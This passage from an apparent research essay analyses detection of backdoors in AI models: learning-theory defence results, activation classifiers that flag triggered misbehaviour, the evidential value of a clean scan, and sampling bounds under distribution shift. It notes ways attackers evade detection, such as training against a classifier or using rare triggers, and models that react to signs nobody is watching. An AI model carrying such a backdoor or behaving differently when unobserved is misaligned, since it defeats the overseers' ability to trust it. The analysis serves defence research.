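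If the functions are easy to learn from examples, the defender can simply label random inputs with the suspect function, train a fresh function on these labels, and check whether the two agree on the suspicious input. Suppose there are two possible outputs, 10,000 examples are enough to reach 99% accuracy, and the attacker has changed the function's output on one input in 10 million. The examples then have only a 0.1% chance of including one of these triggers, so the fresh function almost always resembles the unaltered function. It disagrees with the altered function on about 99% of triggers, and with an unaltered function on about 1% of ordinary inputs.

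This works only if the trigger is random, since an attacker who could choose it would pick an input that the fresh function gets wrong. Christiano and colleagues show that a defender with unlimited computing power can succeed roughly when ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, a measure of how many arbitrary labels a class of functions can fit. For defenders with limited computing power, they prove that any class that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently, and that defence is easier than learning for some decision trees. But if it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful about how it works, no efficient defence exists for the class of all programs of moderate size.

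Neither paper settles the question for networks trained in the ordinary way. The impossibility results show that some undetectable backdoors exist in a class of functions, but gradient descent on poisoned data produces only certain members of that class. The backdoors tested so far usually also activate on inputs close to the trigger. The positive results don't transfer to ordinary networks either. A standard ReLU network with 8 billion weights has a VC dimension of at least several billion, so the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion. Real triggers are also not random, whether an attacker picks a phrase or a model reacts to signs that nobody is watching.

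Recognising a trigger when it arrives seems easier than finding it in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites simple classifiers of activations that, without examples of the trigger, detected when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99. An attacker might defeat such a classifier by training the model against it.

### What an unsuccessful search is worth

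The value of finding nothing depends on how often the search finds triggers that exist. Suppose that one model in 100 from some source has a backdoor. If a scanner catches 36 of 41 backdoors and gives no false alarms, a clean result lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.12%. A scanner that catches half of them lowers it to 0.5%. If the attacker prepared for the scanner and it catches none, the probability stays at 1%. The LessWrong proposal similarly treats finding nothing as fairly strong evidence only if the method has kept finding dangers before. These estimates depend on test backdoors that resemble the real ones, which nobody can guarantee when the attacker is unknown.

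If 3 million inputs sampled independently from a distribution D produce no unwanted output, then with 95% confidence the probability of unwanted output under D is below one in a million. An optimiser that fails to find a trigger gives no such bound, because it may have got stuck. The sampling bound applies only to the behaviour as defined. For example, ARC suggests defining "writes buggy code" by whether another model finds a bug when asked, so the count would omit any bug that model misses.

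The bound is weaker for inputs drawn from a distribution other than D. If no input is more than w times as probable in use as under D, the probability of failure in use is at most w times the bound. For everyday users whose requests differ moderately from the test inputs, w might be 10, which raises the bound from one in a million to one in 100,000. But if the trigger has a probability of 10⁻¹² under D and an attacker types it every time, w is 10¹² and the bound becomes a million, which rules out nothing because no probability exceeds 1.

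A test under D gives no bound for inputs that D leaves out, so ARC proposes making D wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability. This restores a bound in principle, but it makes each trigger extremely rare. In a text of 20 random tokens, a particular three-token phrase appears with probability about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, so plain sampling would need about 6 × 10¹⁴ runs without a failure to rule it out. Splitting and importance sampling reduce that number only if the score rises as inputs get closer to the trigger, and extrapolating from ordinary activations depends on assumptions that a hidden trigger can violate.
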